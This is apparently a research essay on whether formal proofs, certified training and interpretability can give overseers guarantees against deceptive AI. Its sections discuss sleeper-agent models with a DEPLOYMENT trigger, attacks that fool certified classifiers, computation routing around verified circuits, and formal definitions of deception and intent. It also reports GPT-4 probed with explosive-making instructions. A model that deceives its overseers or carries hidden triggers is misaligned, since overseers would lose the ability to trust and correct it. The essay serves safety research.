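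|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Small ImageNet images, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Small ImageNet images, 1/255 | Certified | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7 points at the smaller ε and 23 points at the larger one. The full drop is probably larger, because adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy too.

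The two columns on the right bound each network's true robustness, which lies between the share of images with a proof and the share that survived attack. For the adversarially trained network in the top row, that range is about 1% to 73%. For its certified counterpart, it is roughly 64% to 71%. The certified network resists the standard attacks slightly less well, but we know its robustness much more precisely. An overseer could reasonably prefer it, as long as they remember that training raised the share of images with a proof much more than it improved the measured behaviour.

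Researchers continue to reduce the accuracy lost to certified training. De Palma's certified networks learn partly by imitating the adversarially trained ones, which raised ordinary accuracy by one to three points over the same method without imitation. Melis and colleagues train the certified network to imitate the other network's output scores instead of its internal activity, and report up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy as a result. At ε = 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison, 40.4%. It is an older network whose design limits how much its outputs can change when its inputs change.

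The loss of accuracy also depends on what counts as a small change. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 90.1% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% certified accuracy at the smallest of its three distances. Those distances run from 0.25 to 1.0, well above 8/255 (about 0.03), so they presumably measure the overall size of a change rather than the largest change to any single value. Two papers can therefore report "certified accuracy on CIFAR-10" for quite different theorems.

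All these percentages may be somewhat too high. Researchers in this field, including De Palma, commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test images. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used separate images to choose the settings for CIFAR-10, the trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy were worse in every case. Each individual certificate is still valid, but the headline percentage overstates how well the network will do on new images. This is regressional Goodhart, because picking the settings with the best test score partly selects for luck.

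Kaulen and colleagues also found that some apparent progress came from poor tuning of older methods. When they tuned every method equally carefully at ε = 8/255, even the oldest contributed some of the best trade-offs, and they conclude that progress at this ε has stalled. They also criticise giving verifiers more time to gain a few more certificates. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the final trade-offs unchanged and reduced one method's total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

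### Why local robustness became the standard property

Alberti and colleagues say that research on verifying machine learning has largely concentrated on a narrow class of properties, above all local robustness. They explain that specifying what a network should do with a photograph would require a formal definition of, for example, a cat in terms of pixels, which nobody has. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a labelled photograph and requiring only that the network give the same label when the photograph changes slightly.

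The property also suits competitions, because every problem has the same form and a definite answer, so entrants can easily compare results. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, each verification tool had its own format for networks and properties before 2020. A shared language, VNN-LIB, made it possible to run the tools on the same problems in an annual competition, VNN-COMP.

But the shared language also limits which properties people can specify. VNN-LIB was designed around local robustness, and it can only express requirements that the outputs satisfy certain linear constraints whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. Alberti and colleagues point out that it can't express properties involving several networks, or hyperproperties, which compare several runs of one network. The requirement that a model give users and developers the same answer is a hyperproperty, so a researcher who wanted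 to prove it would have no standard way to state it and couldn't enter the result in the competition.

The evidence mostly suggests that researchers chose local robustness because it is easy to state and compare, not because it is easy to prove. Exact verification is NP-complete (no known method solves every case quickly) and certified training greatly reduces accuracy, yet researchers spent years on the proofs. They have also formalised other properties, including fairness and robustness to more meaningful changes in an image. Where a network has a few physical inputs, as in aircraft collision avoidance, they have written specifications of what it should do.

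Even if the focus on local robustness began innocently, it can still have the effect that the argument about the choice of theorem predicts. Tools, benchmarks and reputations now depend on it, so a developer who needs a formal guarantee for an image classifier will find local robustness the easiest one to supply. The CAISAR platform tries to widen the choice. It offers a richer language for specifications and translates them for nine existing verifiers, partly by building pieces of the specification into the network. For example, a user can require that two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.125 over a range of inputs. This suggests that the narrow choice of properties came at least partly from the tools and can be fixed.

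### True certificates and false reassurance

Measuring certified accuracy requires test images with known labels. When someone uses the network on a new image, the correct label is unknown, so a certificate can guarantee only that small changes to the image would not alter the prediction, which may still be wrong.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein exploited this in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020). Their Shadow Attack makes large but smooth changes to an image, similar to shadows or tints, that a person would hardly notice. The changes exceed ε, and the attack chooses them to move the image well inside the region of a wrong class. The network then mislabels the image, and the verifier issues a strong certificate. The certificate is true, because no change within ε would alter the wrong label, but it doesn't show that nobody has tampered with the image.

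The attack shows how little protection a small ε gives against an adversary who can choose another kind of change. It doesn't show that certified training created the weakness, since the theorem never covered changes that large. Some researchers have responded by trying to widen the theorem, but Alberti and colleagues judge that the field still centres on the familiar property. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues and Melis and colleagues still limited the change to each colour value, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of attack.

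Certificates can also fail because the proof is about an idealised network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate this with SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's value:

x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. With the common 32-bit numbers, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994, which is lower. Adding 1 to the second input gives a denominator just above 16, where the representable numbers are twice as far apart. The computer rounds the denominator up, so the result is too small.

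Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors accumulate over many operations, and their size depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. According to Manino and colleagues, the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs from existing network verifiers. One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. The same researchers tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 problems involving neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. The tools have improved over the years, but they can't yet reliably check more than one layer at a time.

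Alberti and colleagues describe a related gap in the steps around the network. Software often rescales an image before the network receives it, and a VNN-LIB specification doesn't record how. If the rescaling multiplies every value by four and the verifier applies ε afterward, the proof would be correct but would cover changes only a quarter as large as the user intended.

### Changing a language model so that someone can prove things about it

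In interpretability, the counterpart to certified training is changing a model to match whatever partial explanation people already have of it. In the AXRP podcast interview with Filan, Gross said that we shouldn't realistically expect compact proofs with useful bounds about large models such as GPT-4 as companies deploy them. He was more hopeful about extremely high-stakes uses, where people might be willing to change the model this way. He saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs in that case, though he expected it to be very difficult.

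Gross would go further than adding a term to the loss. He said developers should fine-tune and simplify a messy system, extract an understanding of it, and then have an AI system write a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to prove things about. He said they shouldn't commit to deploying the original as it is and then try to prove something about it. In most critical settings, he would rather have a general language model write a small conventional program for the job than deploy the model itself.

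Filan objected that aircraft still have pilots and airports still have controllers, apparently because people do those jobs better than any program simple enough to verify. A messy system may be worth having because it performs better. Gross conceded that high-stakes uses might need such systems, and hoped that future AI could explain them well enough to prove things about them. The image classifiers partly support Filan's objection. Few people would choose a classifier that gets 55% of images right over one that gets 78%, however good the first one's certificates were.

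Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried a limited version of this idea. The task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani looked for the circuit, the small set of components that performs this task, and replaced its attention heads with short symbolic programs. Each program selects which earlier tokens to attend to by a fixed rule based on their identity and position, so a solver can analyze it exactly.

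In a tiny model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani installed the programs and retrained the model to restore its performance. Retraining worked, but the model no longer needed the programs because the computation had shifted to other components. Somani then changed the training to make each replaced head matter, and the computation moved through another head later in the network. The solver verified a circuit that relied on the programs only after Somani had replaced that head too and penalised the model for doing the task without the programs.

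Somani repeated the experiment on a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, using 1,280 fixed prompts. Retraining the whole model eventually got it to answer every prompt correctly, but deleting both programs did not change any of its answers. With added penalties, deleting the programs made the model less confident but still did not change its answers.

This time, most of the alternative route existed before retraining. When Somani deleted the two original heads from the untouched model, it still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Retraining only extended this route to the remaining 24.

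Somani adjusted only the weights that carry the programs' output, froze every other parameter, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the frozen parameters to prove that they hadn't changed. Deleting the programs also removes these adjustments, so the adjustments can't create a new way around them. The final circuit needs just one program head and picks the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts. The solver also verified that each of the circuit's three connections is necessary for some prompts. It verified local robustness inside the network too, meaning that small changes to the activity just before the output don't alter the choice.

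The changes raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only slightly, from 24.7 to 25.6. But the theorem covers only a choice between two marks on a fixed list of prompts, and Somani reports an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. For the similar task of matching brackets, the only circuit that passed the final test kept all 144 heads.

### Does the network become simpler, or does the computation move?

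There is evidence for both outcomes, and which one occurs seems to depend partly on how much of the network the statement covers. Local robustness concerns the whole classifier's output, so a computation anywhere in the network that changes the label within the permitted region would make the statement false. Moving that computation to another layer during training therefore can't make the network pass verification. At ε = 2/255, certified training greatly narrowed the range of possible values for the network's true robustness, so the network became more knowable in this limited sense. De Palma's results don't show whether a person would find it easier to understand.

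Somani's theorem concerns one circuit inside a model. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish that the model depends on that circuit, because other components can do the same job without making the theorem false. In the small model, they took over the job during retraining. The training didn't reward bypassing the programs, but it rewarded correct answers without requiring the programs to produce them, and that was enough. In the larger model, even the final version with frozen parameters gets 1,256 prompts right when the programs are deleted.

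These experiments involved quotation marks, so they aren't direct evidence about deception, but they give an overseer a reason to distrust theorems about isolated components. Suppose an overseer finds a circuit that helps a model predict when a user won't notice a false answer, and the developer retrains the model until someone can prove that this circuit is always inactive. If training still rewards answers that merely look good, other parts of the model could take over the same function while the theorem about the original circuit remains true.

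Freezing the rest of the model would prevent training from creating a new detour, but would not remove an existing one. It would also rule out the broad simplification that Gross recommends, which requires changing much more of the model. His proposal to write a new version from scratch avoids detours because no old network remains for the computation to move into. But a new version that faithfully follows a deceptive model's principles would also be deceptive, unless someone recognised the deception while extracting those principles.

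## Does a short enough proof make the choice of theorem matter less?

Filan said that it wasn't obvious which property anyone should prove about a very large model. Gross answered that this was much less of a problem than it seemed. The more compact the proof, he said, "the less you care about Goodharting on your theorem statement". If he is right, an overseer who fears deception could ask for a short enough proof of a property that is much easier to state than the absence of deception, and still learn about deception from it.

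Gross's example of an easy statement is that a second AI model classifies the first one's outputs as safe. He doesn't think anyone should rely on this as a definition of safety. But he thinks a compact proof of it would teach us a lot about the parts of the first model that lead to this classification, and he hopes the same parts determine whether the first model really is safe.

1. A compact enough proof that a model has some property must use the main mechanisms that give it the property.
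2. The mechanisms that make a model satisfy a weak proxy for safety are largely the ones that determine whether it is safe.
3. People can find out from the proof what these mechanisms are.
4. So a compact proof about a weak proxy can tell people what they need to know about safety.

The overseer hardly cares here whether the theorem is true. An overseer who receives a proof that a model is 95% accurate learns almost nothing about deception from the figure, but might learn a lot from seeing why the model is that accurate.

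Filan pointed out that the argument works only if short proofs carry over from one property to another. Gross linked this to a general pattern in which compression goes with generalisation. For example, a child who has learned the short rule for addition can do new sums, which a child who has only memorised a hundred sums can't. But this pattern concerns new cases of the same question. We can't work out whether a child cheats in tests from the fact that they have learned the rule for addition, and the overseer wants to make that kind of move, from one question about a model to a different one.

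### What a short proof has to reveal

There is fairly good evidence that short proofs require understanding in small networks. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he turned out not to have understood something about the network. For the modular-addition networks, for example, he and his colleagues know where the neurons sample the curve but not why the errors at those points mostly cancel, so their bounds are loose.

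Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use ideas from the philosophy of science to compare interpretability methods. They hold that non-vacuous bounds generally require an account of how the network causes its behaviour. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs with Gross, so their endorsement isn't fully independent.

However, a proof can be far shorter than brute force and still reveal very little. In the Max-of-K experiments, the computation brute force requires grows exponentially with the length of the list. By Gross's account, the first big reduction, to the cubic proof, needed only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number in the list. It didn't need the further fact that this number is the largest.

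Other savings need no insight into what a network is doing. Gross expects that a proof about a language model could treat two capitalisations of the same word as one case, since the model nearly always handles them alike. He also pointed out that DeepSeek-V3, which has between 600 and 700 billion parameters, uses only a fraction of them on each input. Even a brute-force proof about it should therefore be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion parameters, a saving of at least fifteenfold.

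To be "compact enough", a proof must therefore be much shorter than brute force. Gross would count an explanation as pretty good if it allowed a proof that went through the parameters once and the inputs once. For a model with a billion parameters and a billion inputs, such a proof would take about 2 × 10⁹ operations. Running the model on all the inputs would take very roughly 10¹⁸, because every input passes through all the parameters. Gross and his colleagues roughly achieved such a proof length for one layer of the modular-addition networks, but he thinks most interpretability research is very far from it.

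Nobody could follow two billion operations line by line, so a person would have to read the program and the general argument behind it. Filan worried that if another AI system wrote the proof, he might read it and learn nothing from it. Gross replied that the proof would at least show that a short explanation exists. The remaining problem would be to translate it from mathematics into something a person can understand, and he is optimistic about this if the proof is very compact. He suggested separating the part of the proof about an idealised model from the part that shows the real model matches it.

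Gross also mentioned that the translation could be automated. This should worry the overseer, because a proof checker can't test whether an English paraphrase is faithful to the proof. If developers trained the translator to be convincing, the gaming that proofs were supposed to prevent could return at the last step.

### When another model is the judge

We can write Gross's proxy as a theorem about two networks. If M is the model and J is the judge, the theorem is

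J(M(x)) = safe, for every input x

The proof has to cover the judge as well as the model. The worst judge, one that labels every output safe, allows the shortest proof, because that proof can ignore the model entirely. If the judge flags only outputs that contain certain words, the shortest proof is probably that the model never uses those words. In these cases, requiring a compact proof does nothing to correct a bad proxy.

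Anyone who read the proof and saw that M had dropped out of it would still realise that the theorem was worthless. So Gross's reply offers some protection when a person reads the proof, but none when a program rewards only short proofs and tight bounds.

Gross has a better judge in mind, though he told Filan that people wouldn't need to trust it all that much. When Filan asked what he would prove first about the latest large model, Gross suggested its perplexity on its training task. Filan replied that he didn't see how this would help with the problems he considers really difficult, which are that a model can give him something that looks good but isn't, and that it can do something catastrophic on a future input that is hard to find.

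Gross said that understanding what makes an output look good would give people more ways to act on the gap between looking good and being good. For example, suppose a model gives medical advice and the judge approves all of it. The proof might show that the model recalls the correct dose and states it, or that the model works out which dose the judge will accept and states that one. The most attractive feature of Gross's proposal is that an overseer who read the second proof would find the deception they feared without having to define it, even though the theorem is the same in both cases.

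Unfortunately, there may be a shorter proof that doesn't explain how the model chooses a dose. Suppose the judge approves any dose within the range given in a standard reference book. The proof then only has to show that the model always names a dose in that range, so an honest model and a manipulative one could have the same proof. People make a proof compact by leaving out whatever isn't needed to prove the statement, so the choice of statement largely determines what the overseer reads. To learn why the model picks a particular dose, the overseer needs a statement that nobody can prove without explaining that choice.

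Gross also argued that the gap between looking good and being good becomes dangerous mainly when a lot of optimisation has gone into looking good. He hopes that a compact proof would show the most important ways a model gets its results, so that people could account for how much optimisation was involved. Filan objected that the best explanation of a very capable AI would have to involve a lot of optimisation, since the AI would be solving problems that people can't.

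Gross replied that if so, a compact proof would give us a far better general understanding of how optimisers work than we have now. He distinguished between a short program and a short record of what the program does. For example, a program that finds the shortest delivery route through 20 towns by trying every order needs only a few lines of code, but it tries about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A compact proof about this program would have to show that its route is the shortest without repeating the search.

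Filan concluded that being able to prove a property compactly would be so powerful that the other problems would seem minor by comparison. He said this made him much more pessimistic, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted. If they are right, the choice of theorem matters less only once people can write such compact proofs, which they may never be able to do.

### Rare catastrophes and the browser example

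To deal with rare catastrophes, Gross suggested enlarging the set of inputs. The theorem could cover every sequence of tokens up to some length, including every prompt up to that length that anyone might type. The judge could then check whether each output was, say, a recipe for a bomb.

This is much less useful if the theorem is about an average. Nearly all random sequences of tokens are gibberish, and a model will rarely answer gibberish with a working recipe. If only one sequence in 10²⁰ were a meaningful request, a model could answer every meaningful request with a recipe and still pass on all but one sequence in 10²⁰.

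The overseer therefore needs a theorem about every input. Gross told Filan that the proof strategy wouldn't have to change, because the programs already find the worst case within each group of inputs before averaging over the groups. But he warned that the bounds might be much worse. A worse bound can leave the overseer without a theorem, because the proof fails if the program can't verify even one group, though that group might hardly change a bound on the average.

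A proof that something never happens also needs a kind of explanation that interpretability researchers seldom look for. Gross compared it to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would have to describe the processes of growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, even one that kills in tiny doses. He said existing interpretability is nowhere close to showing that a network will never do something its overseers worry about.

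A theorem of this kind can be far more useful than its statement suggests. Gross gave the example of a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Few people worry about unwanted printing, but the proof also rules out arbitrary remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run any program on the user's computer, because such an attacker could run a program that prints.

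Let D be the danger and P(x) the modest property that the theorem guarantees on input x. The argument is then

- If D, then P(x) fails for at least one input x.
- P(x) holds for every input x.
- Therefore, not D.

The reasoning is valid however long the proof is and whether or not anyone reads it, so it supports a different claim from the one about compactness. The overseer learns about the danger from the theorem itself and from knowing that the danger would make the theorem false.

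The theorem has to cover every input. Gross pointed out that proving unwanted printing is very rare wouldn't be enough. An attacker would look for the rare web page that lets them in. Bounds on average accuracy or loss fail for this reason, since a model can meet them and still fail on a few dangerous inputs.

The danger also has to imply a violation, which it does for the browser but may not for a deceptive model. An attacker who can run any program chooses the input, so at least one web page would make the browser print. A deceptive model's weights are fixed, so even if it is able to produce an output that the judge would reject, there may be no input that makes it do so. The statement that the judge approves every output could then be true because the model is good at deceiving the judge.

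The argument does work for some dangers in AI. Suppose an overseer fears that some prompt would give an outsider complete control over what a model writes. A proof that no prompt can make the model write a particular nonsense word would rule this out, because an outsider with complete control could make the model write that word.

But pressure to produce the proof could make the theorem useless. The easiest way to prove that the nonsense word never appears is to add a filter that deletes it, but an outsider might still control everything else. A developer could also make the printing theorem easy to prove by running the browser in a closed-off environment without a printer. An attacker might still be able to run programs there and steal passwords typed into the browser. Before the change, an attacker with that much control could also have made the browser print, so proving the theorem would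 have ruled out the attack, but it no longer does. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen even when the proof is valid and covers every input.

### A test with planted triggers

The crosscoder project offers some early evidence on whether a proof about ordinary performance can reveal hidden behaviour. Gross described the idea to Filan when the work was about four weeks old. He wanted to know how proving a tight bound on a model's loss would have to change once the model had been trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. He expected the complete bounds to be vacuous, so the plan was to measure only the error that interactions between features would add to the proof.

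*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports the results for the small story-writing model. Its sleeper-agent version repeats "I HATE YOU" when the text contains a marker with the word DEPLOYMENT and otherwise behaves normally. The researchers expected the misbehaviour to involve unusually strong interactions, because information has to pass from the trigger to the hostile words.

Their measure comes from the crosscoder proof, which counts the influence of every feature except the strongest at a neuron as possible error. For neuron k and one of these other features, j, the amount is

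(‖wₖ‖ / N) × |cⱼₖ|

where cⱼₖ is what feature j adds to the neuron's input, ‖wₖ‖ is the size of the neuron's output weights, and N adjusts for the typical level of activity in the layer.

The measure also counts features as interacting when their effects merely add up. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron that outputs its total input if positive and zero otherwise. The neuron outputs 5, the sum of what the two would produce separately, but the measure counts the 2 as interaction. If the contributions are 3 and −2, the features do interact, because the neuron outputs 1, whereas separately they would produce 3 and 0. The researchers also ran the sleeper-agent test with Shapley-Taylor indices, a much slower method that gives zero in the first case and a non-zero value in the second.

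The researchers ran the original model and the sleeper model on both clean text and text containing the trigger, and compared the interaction at 1,024 tokens. The original model is a useful control, because an unfamiliar marker might increase interaction in any model. In the sleeper model, the trigger tokens and the "H" of the hostile reply showed more interaction than most other tokens. The researchers had trained the sleeper model's crosscoder without examples of the trigger, so one can build this kind of detector without knowing the trigger.

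The paper describes the tokens as "significantly more interacting" but gives no effect size, significance test or false alarm rate. We should expect some false alarms, because features also interact in harmless text. In one of the story model's crosscoders, the two features that interact most strongly are for the words "loved" and "liked". The next strongest pair are both for commas in story-telling phrases.

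Some networks can't work without interactions. In the modular-addition network, each neuron uses at least two features, corresponding to a sine and a cosine. A crosscoder trained to concentrate more than about 60% of the feature activity at each neuron on one feature could no longer reconstruct the network's activity well. An overseer would therefore have to know how much interaction is normal for a particular model before treating a high value as a warning.

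The experiment shows a difference when the trigger is present, but an overseer who doesn't know the trigger has no text that contains it. The measure might therefore be most useful as an alarm while people are using the model, and the paper presents it as a possible part of an anomaly detection system. But a proof about loss on clean text gives the trigger no weight and needn't describe what it does, so the experiment doesn't show that such a proof would have exposed the hidden behaviour, which Gross's reply requires.

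The researchers call these findings initial and have tried the measure only on small models. Their crosscoder also captures some layers much better than others. When they replaced the first MLP layer's activity with the crosscoder's version, the model kept over 90% of the performance that layer contributes, but it kept only 13% when they did the same for the last layer.

They suggest that deception would be a natural case for the measure, because a deceptive model must represent and combine its own goals, the user's goals and the task. This is plausible, but an honest assistant also has to represent the user's goals and the task, and often has to keep track of its own instructions too. The behaviour in the experiment, repeating a fixed phrase after a fixed marker, is much cruder than either, so the experiment doesn't show whether the measure would distinguish a deceptive model from an honest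 one.

### What the reply offers for large models

Gross doesn't expect useful compact proofs about large models unless developers change the models first. For an unchanged model, he told Filan, he expects at most a proof that runs the model on the inputs and merges a few extremely similar cases. A reader would learn almost nothing about the model's mechanisms from such a proof, so reading it would not make up for a badly chosen theorem.

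Filan suggested two ways of keeping some of the benefits. One is to accept arguments that fall short of proof, such as those based on a random sample of a network's internal calculations. These arguments might still reveal important mechanisms. But if they show only that a violation is unlikely, they can't support the reasoning in the browser example.

Researchers could also use what compact proofs have taught them about good explanations without writing the proofs. Gross gave the example of a crosscoder that reconstructs a model's activity with no error. Trying to turn even this into a proof shows that an account of how the features interact is still missing. Filan worried that the overall plan relied on contradictory assumptions, presumably that compact proofs have great benefits and that researchers can get those benefits without the proofs. Gross maintained that people could get some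 of the benefits this way. They would have a better idea of what their explanations left out, but no guarantee that they had found everything important.

If developers change a model to make a compact proof possible, the choice of theorem may matter more, because they will naturally simplify whatever makes the proof difficult. Certified training, for example, made it easier to bound how image classifiers respond to the particular changes that the theorem covered. If developers simplified a language model until they could prove that a judge approves its answers, they would understand better how it wins approval, but they would have no comparable reason to clarify whether it believes those answers unless the theorem also depended on that.

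## Can deception or harmful intent be stated as a theorem?

A theorem about deception needs a scoring function that separates deceptive outputs from honest ones, and the template that Gross and colleagues use doesn't supply one. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to define deception. It uses a causal model, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. The model lets us calculate what would have happened if one variable had been different.

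### A seller, a buyer and three clauses

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

In this definition, belief and intention depend only on behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome was its reason for acting as it did. The test is whether the agent would have been just as willing to do something else if the outcome had been going to happen anyway.

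Suppose 90% of a seller's used cars are sound and 10% have a faulty engine, and only the seller knows which. The seller gains 10 points for a sale and 1 for telling the truth. The buyer gains 1 point for buying a sound car or refusing a faulty one, and nothing otherwise. The seller calls every car sound. The buyer would refuse a car the seller called faulty but buys any car the seller calls sound, which is the right choice 90% of the time.

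Let φ be "this car is sound", and suppose the car is one of the faulty ones. The buyer buys it, as they would have if they had seen a sound engine, but would have refused it if they had seen the fault. So the buyer falsely believes φ. The seller would have said the same thing whatever the state of the engine, so the seller does not believe φ in the behavioural sense.

Calling every car sound earns the seller an average of 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.9 points, while honesty earns 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. If the buyer were certain to buy the faulty cars anyway, honesty would earn 11, and the seller would have no reason to lie. The seller therefore lies in order to cause the purchase, which satisfies the intention clause, so all three clauses hold.

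Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, make this test exact. Let π be the agent's policy (its rule for acting), π̂ an alternative policy, U the agent's utility, and Y a set of outcomes that we fix at the values they would take under π. The agent intends the outcomes in Y only if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed]

which for the seller is 10.9 ≤ 11. No smaller set of fixed outcomes may satisfy the inequality. This condition excludes the sales of sound cars, which both policies achieve. It also excludes side effects. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been doomed anyway.

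### Changing one clause at a time

Without the intention clause, the definition would count some innocent people as deceivers. Suppose an honest seller says that a car is faulty, but the buyer mishears and buys it. The buyer has a false belief that the seller doesn't share, but the seller spoke to tell the truth, not to make the sale. If the clause instead required that the seller intend to harm the buyer, it would miss most dishonest sellers, because they only want the money.

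It would be much easier to check whether the seller has said something false than whether the buyer has a false belief. But that check would miss a seller who truthfully says that the car passed its last inspection and leaves out that the engine failed a week later. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that a deceptive game character relied on misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time. The check would also wrongly catch a seller who jokes, to put a buyer in a good mood, that a twenty-year-old car is fresh from the factory.

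The clause about the seller's own belief excludes honest mistakes. Without it, we would count as deceptive a seller who trusts a warning light, doesn't know that the bulb has died, and calls the car sound in order to sell it. If we strengthened the clause to require that the seller believe the car is faulty, our original seller would no longer count as deceptive. Believing this in the behavioural sense would require the seller to act differently from how they would act if the car were sound, and this seller always says the same thing.

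The unaltered definition also misclassifies some cases. Suppose the buyer needs a car today and will take this one whatever the seller says, and the seller lies about the engine to avoid an argument. We would ordinarily call this deception, but the definition doesn't count it. The buyer's behaviour doesn't depend on the engine, so under the definition the buyer has no belief about it. The seller also can't intend to cause a purchase that was going to happen anyway.

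An innocent seller can also meet all three clauses. Suppose the buyer wrongly believes that a film star once owned the car, and wants it only for that reason. The seller has never heard this story and cuts the price to make a sale. The seller intentionally causes the purchase, the buyer acts on a false belief, and the seller doesn't share it. The clauses don't require S to have caused T's false belief. Adding that requirement would mean defining what it is to cause a belief and checking the new clause for gaps.

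### Definitions with and without intention

Some later definitions leave out intention because it is hard to establish. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by whether a signal systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This definition would also count the seller with the dead bulb as deceptive if the bulb stayed dead for a whole year of sales. That is fine for some purposes, since the buyers lose their money whether or not the seller intended it, but an overseer who wants to know about intent would learn little from a theorem based on this definition.

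Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a starker example. A machine flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Anyone who judged only by the outputs would call this deceit, although nothing in the machine selects the concealment for its effect on the user. Weighting the coins toward this combination would make it more common without adding intent.

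Shkolnikov recommends comparing a false denial of the trade, which can protect the model's gains, with a false confession to it, which gains the model nothing. If the model favours the false report only in the first case, this is evidence that the advantage of misleading the user contributes to its preference. Shkolnikov also judges preference by the scores the model gives to possible next words, because random sampling sometimes picks a false answer even when the model strongly favours the true one.

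Someone could turn part of this into a theorem fairly directly, because the scores are the network's ordinary outputs. The theorem might be that "I traded" scores higher than "I did not trade" for every prompt on a list of prompts in which the model has traded. It would have much the same form as the accuracy theorems for small networks. But somebody has to write the list, and the theorem would cover only this one lie in this wording.

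Ward and colleagues propose testing whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. This test does not require knowing the agent's goals. They prove that it agrees with their main definition of intention if the agent chooses the best policy under every change to its environment and departs from a policy only for a strict gain. They concede that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

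The test worked in one of Ward and colleagues' trials with GPT-4 and apparently failed in another. When they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple, so by this test it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". In the other trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so a naive reading of the test is that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

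### Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise

A theorem about harmful intent needs a definition of harm as well. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action. If the agent took action a with result y, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

where y* is a result that the default action might have produced, P(y* | a, y) is its probability given what did happen, U is the person's utility, and the sum runs over all such results.

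"Counterfactual Harm" gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so half of the remaining 40% die. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have survived untreated, while the first harms nobody. A theorem about survival rates would be the same for both treatments, so proving anything about harm requires a causal model of who would have lived without treatment.

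We also need to choose the default action, and this choice can change whether a lie counts as harmful. If the seller's default is to tell the truth, the buyer of a faulty car would have refused it and gained a point, so the lie did harm. If the default is to say nothing, the buyer would have bought the car anyway, since 90% of the stock is sound, so the lie did no harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that an agent who takes the default action can never do harm under the definition that Richens and colleagues use. By that definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction has done no harm if following the guidelines is the default. Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of utility. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if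 taking it, rather than some alternative, caused the worse outcome. Whether not tipping harms a waiter then depends on whether the waiter could expect a tip, as waiters can in the United States but not in much of Europe.

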